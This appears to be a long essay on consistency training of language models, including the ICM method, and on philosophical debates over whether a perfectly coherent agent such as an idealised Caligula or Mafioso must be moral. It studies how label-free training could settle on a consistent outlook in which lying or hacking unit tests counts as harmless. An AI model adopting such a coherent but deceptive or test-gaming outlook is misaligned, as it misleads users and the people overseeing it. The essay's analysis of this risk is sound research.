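# Coherent but monstrous moral outlooks and the limits of consistency training

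## What consistency training is and why coherent immoral outlooks matter to it

Consistency training is a family of machine-learning methods that reward a model for giving answers that are consistent with one another. In most other training, developers give a language model a question whose answer they already know, compare its reply with that answer, and adjust the model to bring the two closer. This works well for arithmetic, where answers can be checked. But people disagree about moral questions such as euthanasia, eating meat, and what the rich owe the poor, and no measurement shows who is right. A developer who wants a model to have good moral judgment must either pick some people's answers to train on or find a way to train without known answers.

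Choosing which people's answers to use is difficult. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes two large collections of moral labels. The Commonsense Norm Bank holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations, and its makers offer it as a description of what the participants thought, not as a standard. ETHICS has more than 130,000 short scenarios, mostly from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its makers removed the ambiguous ones. Labels of this kind record one group's opinions on cases that group found fairly easy.

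Consistency training offers a way round the problem. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define it as any procedure that pushes a model towards similar outputs across related inputs, or across repeated samples, without labelled target answers. In symbols, training shrinks the average of

d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of drawing a reply, f picks out the feature of the model's output under comparison, and d measures how far apart the two results are. No term in the formula stands for the right answer.

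Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) put the idea more generally in *Position*. They start from a function that scores a group of answers by how well they fit together, for example 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they do not. Suppose a model condemns lying to a friend for money, but in another conversation approves of lying to Anna, a friend, for fifty dollars. A grader who saw only one of the conversations might notice nothing odd, but a function that scores both answers together can catch the inconsistency.

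Such a score doesn't show which of the two answers should change. The model could become consistent by giving up the lie to Anna or by giving up its objection to lying. "Consistency is not the same as correctness", as Africa and Mani put it, and a model can be consistently deceptive as easily as consistently helpful. Pres and colleagues recommend pairing the consistency score with an ordinary loss that compares single answers with known truths or keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Otherwise training may lead to trivial solutions, such as giving the same reply to everything. In morals the developer lacks known truths, which leaves only the earlier version of the model as an anchor, so the result depends heavily on what that version already contained.

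### Four meanings of coherence

Coherence is the fit among an agent's judgments and aims. The word covers at least four different requirements, and arguments about immoral but coherent agents often go wrong because its meaning shifts from one requirement to another.

The weakest is the absence of contradiction. Nobody should believe both that an act is wrong and that it is not.

Preferences can also clash, so they are usually required to be stable and transitive. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. An agent who instead prefers C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more again to get C back, ending where he began with less money. Stability concerns whether preferences hold over time. Neta, in *Coherence*, imagines Vacillating Vanya, who orders chocolate because he prefers it to vanilla, then prefers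 vanilla as soon as he has ordered. Vanya holds no contradictory beliefs at any moment, but he can never be satisfied with anything he picks.

Consistency also involves fitting means to ends. If a woman intends to catch the noon train and knows she must leave now to catch it, but doesn't intend to leave now, her plan is defective, even if her beliefs and preferences are otherwise sensible.

The most demanding requirement is that judgments be both consistent and mutually supporting. A principle explains particular verdicts, the verdicts support the principle, and a person who knew most of the judgments could work out the rest.

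Neta points out that requirements of coherence govern combinations of attitudes, which matters for all four. The rule against believing both a claim and its negation forbids holding the two beliefs together but allows either one alone. So if a cruel aim conflicts with a kind one, coherence doesn't determine which to drop. Neta's test for a requirement of rationality doesn't rule out cruelty either. By that test, an agent who breaks such a requirement escapes their own ruin only by good luck. A man who wants other people to suffer passes as well as anybody if his bets, plans and preferences are in good order.

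A whole moral theory can also be coherent. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (Sayre-McCord, 1985) sets three conditions for this. The theory's principles must never give conflicting directives, a path of justification must connect every principle to the others, and the theory must answer every moral question that counts as legitimate under it. Utilitarianism, roughly the doctrine that one should maximise the good, easily meets all three because one principle resolves every conflict, justifies every lesser rule and answers every question. But Sayre-McCord observes that a theory can meet them and still "fail to generate even a single intuitively attractive moral evaluation". For example, replacing "maximise the good" with "minimise the good" and changing nothing else gives a theory that is just as consistent, connected and complete.

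The conditions exclude some theories. One whose only command is to keep every promise will fail as soon as two promises conflict. Sayre-McCord also argues that a coherent theory can in effect have only one first principle, since several would need a rule of priority, and that rule would either lack a justification or become the real first principle. This should worry anyone who hopes that coherence favours decent people, because most of them care about honesty, kindness and fairness but could not say what ranks these values, while a person with a single overriding aim has nothing to rank. Sayre-McCord holds that the coherence of a working moral theory is "overwhelming evidence that it is wrong".

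Still, Sayre-McCord reports a reason the philosopher Peter Geach gave for wanting coherence in morals. Unless people must justify what they do by principles they apply evenly, prejudice, malice and self-interest can pass for principle. A demand for coherence makes a hypocrite who condemns theft but steals explain himself, though it puts much less pressure on a man who approves of theft.

### Reflective equilibrium and what goes into it

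Long before anyone trained a language model, moral philosophers had a method for working without a list of correct answers. John Rawls described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are the ones she makes calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would account for these judgments, and revises either the principles or the judgments until they fit. In the narrow version of the method, she does little more than make her initial opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and she may give up any of her opinions as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant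 method in moral and political philosophy.

Richard Brandt attacked reflective equilibrium in 1979. He argued that coherence makes beliefs more credible only if some of them were credible to begin with, and that being firmly convinced of something does not make it credible. Potter (2010), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes Brandt's summary question: "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Brandt was suspicious because our moral convictions depend heavily on where we grew up, and different parents, teachers and friends would have given us different ones. Potter calls this the garbage-in/garbage-out objection and illustrates it with a non-moral example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which a gambler believes that a six becomes more likely after a long run without one. The gambler can make this belief agree perfectly with a general principle, the popular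 "law of averages", and with every bet he makes, so he is in equilibrium even though he is wrong about dice.

The moral counterpart is someone whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the standard account lets this judgment into the process. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, defended the method by denying that even scientific observations have credibility independently of theory, so moral judgments are no worse off. Other defenders say that Brandt's objection is aimed at the narrow version, and that there is more to be said for someone's view if he has faced every relevant argument than if he has faced none. A person who is still firmly committed to random killing after all that resembles a creationist who goes through the motions of science. T. M. Scanlon adds that we need not call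 a person's principles justified merely because he has searched conscientiously for equilibrium, and that we should compare his starting points and revisions with our own.

These replies may well save reflective equilibrium as a way for people to think. They do so by conceding that reaching a coherent set of judgments does not by itself show that the judgments are right, and this concession is what matters most for machines. Scanlon's remedy needs a second party who reviews the starting judgments and can object to them, and consistency training in its pure form has no such party.

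### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

The most explicit attempt to train on coherence is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed mainly at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM starts with a pretrained model, a language model trained only to predict text and not yet trained in how to behave. Given the start of a document, such a model assigns probabilities to what might come next. To do that well over a vast quantity of human writing, it must have learned something of what people mean by "true", "helpful" or "cruel". Wen and colleagues therefore think developers can draw these concepts out of the model without having to teach them.

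The method takes a pile of unlabelled claims and looks for the set of labels, usually True or False, that gets the highest score. If D is the set of claims with their labels, the score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, hide the label of one claim, show the pretrained model all the other claims with their labels, and read off the probability that it gives to the hidden label. Do this for every claim and add up the logarithms:

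P(D) = Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims )

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is at most zero, and it is close to zero when the model can confidently infer each label from the others, which happens when the labels all seem to follow one idea.

I(D) counts contradictions by adding up a function c over all pairs of labelled claims, where c is 1 if the two labels cannot both be right and 0 otherwise. (Wen and colleagues introduce c as a check that labels are consistent, but it has to count contradictions because the sum lowers the score.) The checks are crude ones, for example that two different answers to the same math problem cannot both be right, or that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradiction. Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search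 moves too slowly.

A few thousand claims have too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches for a good one. It starts by giving random labels to a few claims, typically eight, because the model can't infer the task without any labelled examples, while too many random labels trap the search. At each later step, the program draws a claim, labelled or not, favouring unlabelled claims that are logically related to labelled ones. It gives the claim the label to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability, given all the other labels. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program lists the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and picks the one with the highest score. It compares the total score with the score before the step only after this repair, so a good new label can overturn a bad old one instead of being rejected for contradicting it.

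If the score has gone up, the new labels stay. Otherwise, they stay with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, the search keeps a step that lowers the score by 2 about 82 per cent of the time at the start and about 21 per cent by the thousandth step. Accepting lower scores early on lets the search escape poor sets of labels. When the search ends, developers fine-tune the model on the final labels.

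Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about two moral comparisons. Two of the claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two are that hacking unit tests (cheating on the automatic checks that programmers run on code) is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The table below scores three labellings of these claims, using invented probabilities and an α of 50.

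| Labels, in the order above | Probability of each label, given the others | α · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

The row that labels everything True contradicts itself twice (the sum counts each pair in both orders, hence the 4) and still scores slightly higher. At this weight, a contradiction lowers the score very little, which is why ICM needs a separate repair step. In practice, when Wen and colleagues removed the logical checks, the search almost always ended with the same label on everything in Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

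The row that prefers lying and cheating contains no contradiction, and it follows a single idea just as strictly as the decent row does. It loses only because the pretrained model's prior, the probabilities it gives to possible answers before the training in question begins, assigns its labels lower probability. If the 0.95 and the 0.60 were swapped, the same formula would select the labelling on which lying is harmless. Of the four requirements of coherence, ICM roughly checks for contradiction and checks for mutual support as estimated by the pretrained model. It does not test whether preferences remain stable or whether means suit ends.

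Two of the experiments suggest how strong the prior is. When Wen and colleagues started some TruthfulQA searches with labels that were all wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early mistakes. They also tried to make ICM discover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, but it did no better than guessing. The method finds concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent among the patterns it has learned, so it can't find an eccentric value that the model hasn't learned to associate with the task.

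Relying on salience can cause problems, though. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests of several methods that work without labels from the task itself. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements, the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than fact. The labels were presumably fairly consistent with one another, but they were based on the wrong concept. ICM has done better on moral questions, where Alizadeh and colleagues found that its labels largely match those of human annotators. But that agreement also depends on which moral concept is salient in the model.

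### Caligula, the egoist and the fanatic

Philosophers have long used imagined people to test what coherence can do. These people are often ideally coherent, meaning that they make no factual errors, never contradict themselves and always follow through on their own values. Caligula, here a fictional version of the emperor, values the suffering of others for its own sake. The consistent egoist believes that only his own interests give him reasons, and he applies this without exception. The fanatic puts an ideal above everyone's interests, including his own, and accepts everything that follows from it.

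These characters raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether coherence excludes them in principle, so that anyone who thought hard enough and never contradicted himself would have to give up such values. The second is whether consistency training would reach an outlook like theirs in practice, if it started from a model that had learned from ordinary human writing. If coherence does exclude them, good enough training should lead away from them. If coherence permits them, the second question remains open, because a search can miss a coherent outlook. For example, the labelling on which lying is harmless contained no contradiction, but ICM would still not have selected it with the probabilities in the table.

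## The ideally coherent Caligula in Gibbard and Street

In the 1990s the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that morality follows from consistency, because anyone who values anything at all must recognise duties to other people or contradict himself. Allan Gibbard answered her in a 1999 article, "Morality as Consistency in Living". *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a paper on the later debate, cites that article for the case of the ideally coherent Caligula.

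Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, put Caligula in a group she calls ideally coherent eccentrics in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference." The group also includes a man who lives to count blades of grass and another who highly values clasping his hands. Most people would find the grass-counter sad and the emperor appalling, but it is hard to say what, if anything, either has got wrong.

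### What the case fixes and what it leaves open

Anyone who tells the story properly has to stipulate four things about Caligula:

- He knows all the relevant facts. He doesn't believe that his victims are pretending, or that the gods require their pain.
- He draws valid conclusions from what he knows.
- He takes effective means to his ends. If he needs a road to bring terror to a province, he builds the road.
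- His aims don't conflict. He has no tenderness for a sister and no wish for the people's love that would pull against his cruelty.

Without these conditions, the case would be easy to dismiss. If Caligula tortured people because he thought pain improved their characters, somebody could show him that it doesn't. If he also wanted a contented empire, somebody could point out that torturing people undermined that goal. The historical Caligula, who has a reputation for madness as much as for sadism, would surely fail all four conditions.

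The four conditions don't restrict Caligula's final aims, the things he wants for their own sake. None of them refers to suffering or kindness, and a nurse who cared only about relieving pain could satisfy them equally well.

### How Humean constructivism gives Caligula a reason to torture

Whether Caligula has made a mistake depends on what makes a judgment about reasons true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces the dispute with a question from Plato: do we value things because they are valuable, or are they valuable because we value them? Moral realists give the first answer and constructivists the second. Street's Humean constructivism applies the second answer to reasons of every kind.

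Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's definition, on which something is a reason for an agent, A, if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". The test is purely formal because it checks only how the agent's judgments fit together and doesn't specify anything as worth having.

Street explains what this fit involves with an example about travel, which Berker breaks into steps in the seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013). A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. She also judges that she can do so only by plane, and that she has no reason to get on a plane. Street holds that nobody can make all three judgments at once in full awareness. If the woman sincerely said all this, she would show that she didn't really think she had to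 get to Rome, because part of judging that you must reach an end is accepting that you have reason to take the necessary means.

Street then extends the point to a woman who judges that she must get to Rome but doesn't know that she can get there only by plane. Her judgment commits her to whatever getting there requires, so by her own standards she has a reason to fly, although she hasn't noticed it. If an agent's reasons are whatever her own judgments support under scrutiny, as constructivists believe, then she really does have a reason to fly.

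The same argument applies to Caligula, since it doesn't depend on the end being a trip to Rome. He judges that he has conclusive reason to make as many people suffer as he can. Suppose that this requires a staff of torturers. By his own standards he then has a reason to employ them, and if Street's theory is right, he has that reason in fact.

Street allows that people can be wrong about their reasons, so one might hope that scrutiny would remove Caligula's aim itself. In Berker's version of one of her examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her. She also judges that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, and she doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street settles the conflict in favour of the judgment that Beth holds more deeply, which depends on how strongly she holds it and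 how central it is to everything else she values. Beth therefore has no conclusive reason to eat the chili, even if she thinks she does.

An ordinary cruel man might be wrong in the same way if his cruelty was ruining a marriage he valued more. But cruelty is central to everything Caligula values, and it conflicts with none of his deeper judgments.

On Street's theory, Caligula has a reason to torture people and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no reason not to. The second claim is harder to accept. Many people could grant that a sadist's wishes count for something from his point of view, as long as the victim's pain counts against them. But on this theory the pain gives Caligula no reason to stop, because he doesn't value its absence.

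Street's theory gives fewer reasons to people whose judgments conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone in a café who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also the salad over the soup. Street holds that nobody can genuinely make two judgments that contradict each other so directly, so neither judgment creates a reason. The customer then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are nourishing and cheap. If this objection is sound, the theory gives reasons to a consistent sadist but gives this customer none for ordering soup. Sayre-McCord observes that a theory with one overriding aim has nothing to rank, and the same seems to be true of people.

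Berker doubts the last step of the Rome argument and tests it by bringing in a second person. Suppose Carla judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that he can get there only by plane. By the same reasoning, Carla is committed to thinking that her brother has a reason to fly. But it doesn't follow that he has one, since Carla may be wrong about what he needs to do. People's judgments can therefore commit them to thinking there are reasons that don't exist. To rule this out when people judge their own reasons, Street needs the further claim that an agent's own standpoint determines what reasons the agent has. She maintains that she is only describing what it is to value something. Berker thinks the further claim is a substantive one about reasons, and he seems right, because somebody could fully understand what valuing is and still deny it.

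Caligula's coherence shows only that he is committed to *thinking* that he has reason to torture. One can deny that he has this reason without finding him inconsistent.

### Street's defence of the verdict

Street accepts the verdict but tries to make it less shocking by arguing that ideally coherent eccentrics are much stranger than we first imagine. People who read about Caligula tend to picture a cruel human being who had a mother, gets lonely, and must have some feelings that conflict with his cruelty. A man like that probably does have reasons to stop, even on Street's theory, because his values are mixed. The Caligula of the thought experiment has no such feelings. If we imagine him in detail, he is more like an intelligent creature of another species than a wicked Roman, and it becomes less obvious that he is making a mistake, though he is certainly dangerous.

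This explains part of the reaction to the case, but probably not all of it. Someone can keep the creature's strangeness in mind and still think it has a reason not to torture people, namely that torture hurts them.

Another part of the defence concerns the word "moral". According to a reader's comment under exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Street advises us, when discussing Caligula, to set aside our linguistic intuitions about moral reasons. It may be correct English to say that Caligula has a moral reason not to torture, just as the rules of etiquette give a rude guest a reason to use his napkin. But the guest may still have no reason overall to care about etiquette. Street's theory is about reasons overall, so she can agree that morality forbids what Caligula does and still deny that he has any reason to obey it.

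The same reader, who writes as Angra Mainyu, sees a problem with this. Street argued in a 2006 paper that no evaluative truths hold independently of our attitudes, and her examples included truths about moral right and wrong. But Caligula, or an alien who hunted humans for sport, would plausibly not be morally good whatever anyone's attitudes were. The reader concludes that constructivists may have to accept attitude-independent moral truths and deny that these are evaluative truths. That position is consistent, but it implies that a fully rational being may have no reason to heed moral facts, which is a large concession to base on a point about language.

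On Street's theory, an agent's reasons come from that agent's own values, so Caligula's coherence doesn't change the reasons of people who value his victims' lives. They still have every reason to hide the victims, bar the gates and depose him, whether or not he agrees. The only complaint they lose is that he has overlooked something he was rationally required to see.

Some philosophers think this is the complaint that matters. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that nothing would matter without objective truths about reasons. Street replied in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", published in Peter Singer's collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017). She agrees that there are truths about what we have reason to do, and that we have some idea of what they are, but denies that they hold independently of everyone's attitudes. On her account, the suffering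 of Caligula's victims matters because they and others care about it, and she sees no need for it to matter in some further way.

### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

Street took the title of her 2009 paper from a milder eccentric in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and doesn't think that pain hurts less on them. Parfit thought his preference irrational. If Parfit is right, a person can be irrational without any factual error or contradiction, and perhaps Caligula is irrational too.

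Street distinguishes two ways of reading the story. In one, the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. Once Tuesday begins, he cares about his pain as much as anyone would and bitterly regrets having booked the operation. His earlier self plots to get him onto the operating table, and his later self tries to escape. Like Neta's Vanya, who goes off chocolate as soon as he has ordered it, he lacks stable preferences, so he isn't an example of ideal coherence.

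On Street's other reading, the man's preferences don't change on Tuesdays. She asks us to imagine his Tuesdays vividly. He feels pain but doesn't mind it, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. If he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to schedule his painful appointments for that day.

Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that this man (call him Indy) differs from the one we were asked about. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way to keep track of time, he might one day notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. So his indifference comes from a change in his experience that happens to coincide with a day of the week.

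Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and he disregards Tuesday's pain because it falls on a Tuesday. In the dungeon this man couldn't tell what day it was, and if he wrongly believed it was Wednesday, pain would feel as terrible to him as on any other day.

To separate this man from Indy, Chappell offers them a choice between two treatments with a machine that produces experiences:

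1. The experimenters wait until Tuesday and give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking that it is Wednesday.
2. They wait until Wednesday and give him moderate suffering.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will by definition choose intense suffering on Tuesday over moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy makes that choice, he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering instead, then he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and he seemed reasonable only because he normally doesn't suffer on Tuesdays.

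I think most readers will agree that Chappell has the stronger case about our reactions. Indy won our sympathy because he didn't suffer, and the test removes that reason.

But the test doesn't show that anyone is inconsistent. Chappell's man can rank all his options, keep to the ranking all week and book his operations efficiently. Chappell concludes that the man's indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. Since his preferences are consistent, that judgment is about what he cares about.

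The same argument applies to Caligula. Someone who finds Street's alien emperor less objectionable may be assuming that suffering means something different to him. But we can stipulate that he knows exactly how the rack feels, would hate to be on it himself, and wants other people on it for that very reason. He is as coherent as before, and he again seems to be getting something badly wrong.

### The realist's argument and the replies to it

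Realists use this reaction as an argument against anti-realism. If an agent's reasons depend only on his own values, then a coherent Caligula has no reason not to torture people. But he obviously does have such a reason, so reasons must depend on something besides the agent's values. *Reading Parfit* (Kirchin 2017) explains a similar argument that Parfit makes about pain. If reasons came only from desires, then someone who wanted to undergo great pain could have most reason to do so, which Parfit finds incredible. The argument about Caligula is valid and Street accepts its first premise, so the dispute is over whether he has a reason not to torture people.

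Street answers that realists aren't entitled to their confidence about this. Chappell (2012) sets out Street's challenge in *Knowing What Matters* before replying to it. Any number of moral outlooks are logically consistent, including that of aliens who think that pain is good in itself. Evolution, upbringing and other natural causes gave us the outlook we have. On Parfit's kind of realism, moral truths have no causal influence, so they played no part in shaping it. It would be a striking coincidence if those natural causes had led us to the one true outlook among so many. Street compares a realist who trusts his own values to somebody who insists, without evidence, that he has won the New York Lottery. She argues that, on the realist's own assumptions, we are probably "among the unlucky ones", together with Caligula and the grass-counter.

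Chappell replies that the comparison with a lottery fails. Lottery tickets have equal odds because a physical mechanism draws the winner at random, but no such mechanism selected the moral truth. We therefore have no reason to give every consistent outlook equal odds, and Chappell thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good. He admits that this relies on the moral beliefs that Street questions. Parfit defends such reliance with the example of a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the time. Nobody could give him that proof, even if the clock were right.

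Sepielli, in a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, isn't fully persuaded. We can explain in general terms how our senses detect ordinary objects, and we would trust them less if we couldn't. Sepielli asks why ethics should be different. Chappell's reply shows that realists can stay confident without contradicting themselves, but it leaves largely unexplained why they were lucky enough to have roughly the right values.

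An anti-realist can also reject Street's verdict on Caligula. Gibbard does not appeal to independent moral facts, but he holds, in a slogan that Sepielli quotes, that "thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do". On this view, a moral judgment is something like a plan, and people with different moral views disagree in their plans. Someone can plan for situations she will never face, including being Caligula with all his desires. If her plan for that situation is to leave people alone, she thinks Caligula ought to leave people alone, and she can sincerely call him mistaken.

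Someone who asks why she should avoid hurting people, and then why that reason counts, eventually reaches an intuition, something she accepts without further argument. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, his Berkeley lectures, Gibbard (2007) treats moral judgments as plans that rest on such intuitions. Caligula's plans rest on his own intuitions. Either of them can use consistency to find plans that don't fit their intuitions, but neither can use it to argue the other out of those intuitions.

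### Whether he is mistaken and whether coherence could show it

Much of this dispute conflates the claim that Caligula makes no mistake with the claim that, if he does make one, checking his views for coherence would not reveal it. The main positions combine these claims differently.

| Position | Does Caligula make a mistake? | Could coherence alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Humean constructivism (Street) | No | There is nothing to reveal |
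| Realism, as Chappell defends it | Yes | No |
| Moral judgments as plans (Gibbard) | Yes, according to anyone who plans against cruelty | No |
| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | Yes | Yes |

Only on Korsgaard's position can Caligula be shown to be wrong by testing his outlook for coherence. Chappell says explicitly that realists don't need such a test. He writes that outlooks such as the one that favours pain are "just wrong on the substance", and he finds no fault in their structure. The correct outlook would have the same structure with different contents, so examining the structure alone would not reveal the error.

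Realists may still call Caligula irrational, but they don't mean that he is incoherent. Chappell suggests that only some psychologies fit the moral facts, and that those that do start by taking pain to be bad. On this view, Caligula's psychology doesn't fit, however well he reasons from his own starting points.

For the same reason, a proof of moral realism wouldn't by itself make consistency training safer. To tell whether an unfamiliar species is morally reliable, Chappell recommends finding out what its members care about. If they are sympathetic and promote one another's wellbeing, we can be fairly confident that they are on the right track, and if they enjoy gratuitous torture, we can conclude that they aren't. He concedes that judging them by our own moral views sounds circular. But Caligula would fail this test however consistent he was.

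## Arguments that a fully rational agent could not be Caligula

Korsgaard thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to morality. If she is right, the coherent Caligula that some philosophers describe is impossible, and we should be able to identify his mistake. Alan Gewirth reached a similar conclusion by starting from what every agent needs. More recently, Louis Gularte has tried to reach it by starting from what a torturer would have to understand about pain.

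### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything

Korsgaard starts from something that people can do and, in her view, other animals can't. A giraffe with an impulse to run simply runs. A person can notice the impulse and ask whether it gives her a good reason to run. In lectures that appeared as a book in 1996, Korsgaard builds on this difference roughly as follows:

1. Because people can question their desires, they can act on a desire only by accepting it as a reason.
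2. To accept it they need a principle, and they get their principles from what Korsgaard calls practical identities. These are descriptions under which people value themselves, such as mother, doctor or Catholic.
3. A person could give up any one of these identities but not all of them, since she would then have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. She needs an identity because she is human, a creature that has to act on reasons. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must value her own humanity.
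5. Everyone else has humanity too, so she must value theirs.

Caligula can satisfy the first three steps. He notices an impulse to torture a senator, thinks it over and approves. His practical identity is that of a tormentor, and he acts on it. Korsgaard allows that the argument so far does not rule out being an egoist, or someone who obeys each desire as it comes.

Step 4 is open to doubt because the source of a thing's value needn't be valuable itself. Korsgaard reasons that if things are good because they matter to us, we must take ourselves to matter. But a headache makes aspirin worth having without being valuable itself. Similarly, Caligula could agree that the rack would be worthless to him if he weren't a creature with ends, and draw no conclusion about the worth of such creatures.

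Still, Caligula presumably cares about himself, so suppose he grants that his humanity matters. If he means that it matters, and not just to him, because he is a reflective creature, then the senator's humanity must matter too, since the senator is also a reflective creature. But if he means only that it matters *to Caligula*, consistency requires him to admit only that the senator's humanity matters *to the senator*. He can readily admit that, because it is part of why he finds torturing senators worthwhile.

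Korsgaard sees this gap. She writes that consistency can make me acknowledge that your desires are reasons for you, but "it does not force me to share in your reasons" (quoted in Beyleveld's *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, which defends Gewirth against her). So although her argument is often described as an argument from consistency, she doesn't rely on consistency for the decisive step from acknowledging your reasons to sharing them.

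Korsgaard draws on an argument about language to show that reasons, like meanings, are things people can share. Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that only he could in principle understand, because nothing would separate using a word correctly from merely thinking that one had. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they seem to work out one answer together, rather than two private answers that happen to match. Similarly, a woman who hears someone call her name can walk on, but she will feel that she owes the caller an excuse.

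Korsgaard imagines a victim asking his tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks the tormentor will realise that he would resent it, and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. If the tormentor has this claim on others simply because he is a person, his victim has the same claim on him.

Caligula understands the question, and he would hate to be on the rack. But he could hate it without resenting it, because people who resent something think that somebody ought not to have done it. If a second Caligula tortured him, he would scream and struggle, and he would expect his screams to encourage the man. Similarly, a thief may hate being robbed by another thief without thinking that the other has any reason to leave his purse alone.

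Korsgaard also claims that to hear someone's words as words is already to acknowledge him as a person. That may be true, but Caligula has never doubted that his victims are people, and his pleasure in torturing them depends on it. Beyleveld similarly objects that the appeal to language explains at most why Albert must treat Brenda as an agent if she behaves like one. Albert could do so and still recognise no obligation to her.

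### Cohen's Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, answered Korsgaard with the example of an idealised Mafioso. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and sees no duty to relieve suffering just because it is suffering, or to keep promises just because they are promises. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself and does it, much as a decent person steels herself to keep a promise that has become hard to keep. He binds himself sincerely, and he couldn't live with himself if he failed. If people create obligations by making laws for themselves, the Mafioso seems to have an obligation to kill.

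Korsgaard accepts that, in a sense, a Mafioso's role gives him obligations. But she thinks he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why it matters to be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. That would commit him to valuing humanity in general, and so to leaving the Mafia. He therefore has a deeper obligation to give up the role.

This answer works only if steps 4 and 5 do. If the Mafioso reflects for as long as anyone could ask and concludes that his honour matters *to him*, he hasn't been lazy, and Korsgaard needs some other account of his mistake. O'Shea doubts that she can supply one, arguing in *A Law of One's Own* that she can't justify the standards by which people are supposed to criticise their practical identities, so that making laws for oneself ends in arbitrariness.

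Cohen also worried that if I make a law for myself I can repeal it, and a law I can repeal whenever I like hardly binds me. Velleman (2020) discusses this worry in *Self to Self*. Korsgaard replies that a person who has really made up her mind can't change it without a reason. Velleman finds this reply too weak, because on Korsgaard's theory an agent can gain a reason to drop an old principle just by adopting a new one.

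Velleman's suggestion is more modest than Korsgaard's and in some ways more persuasive. He takes up Bernard Williams's example of a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive for treating her better. Velleman grants that this man may have no reason to be nicer, but thinks he may still be an irrational sort of man to be, because he pursues conflicting projects: he stays married to a woman whom he treats as a stranger or an enemy. Many real brutes are probably like this. But the husband could cure his irrationality either by becoming kinder or by getting a divorce and staying just as unpleasant. Caligula doesn't need to do either, because none of his projects conflicts with his cruelty.

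Other Kantians have given up arguing that immoralists contradict themselves. In *The Mafioso Case*, Bagnoli (2009) argues that immoralists lack full authority over their own lives, because thinking for oneself depends on relating to others as equals. She denies that they must become moral or else be incoherent, and claims only that it would make sense for them to change. A Mafioso who has a few doubts and is fond of his sister might well see the sense in changing, but it is hard to see what would attract Caligula to it.

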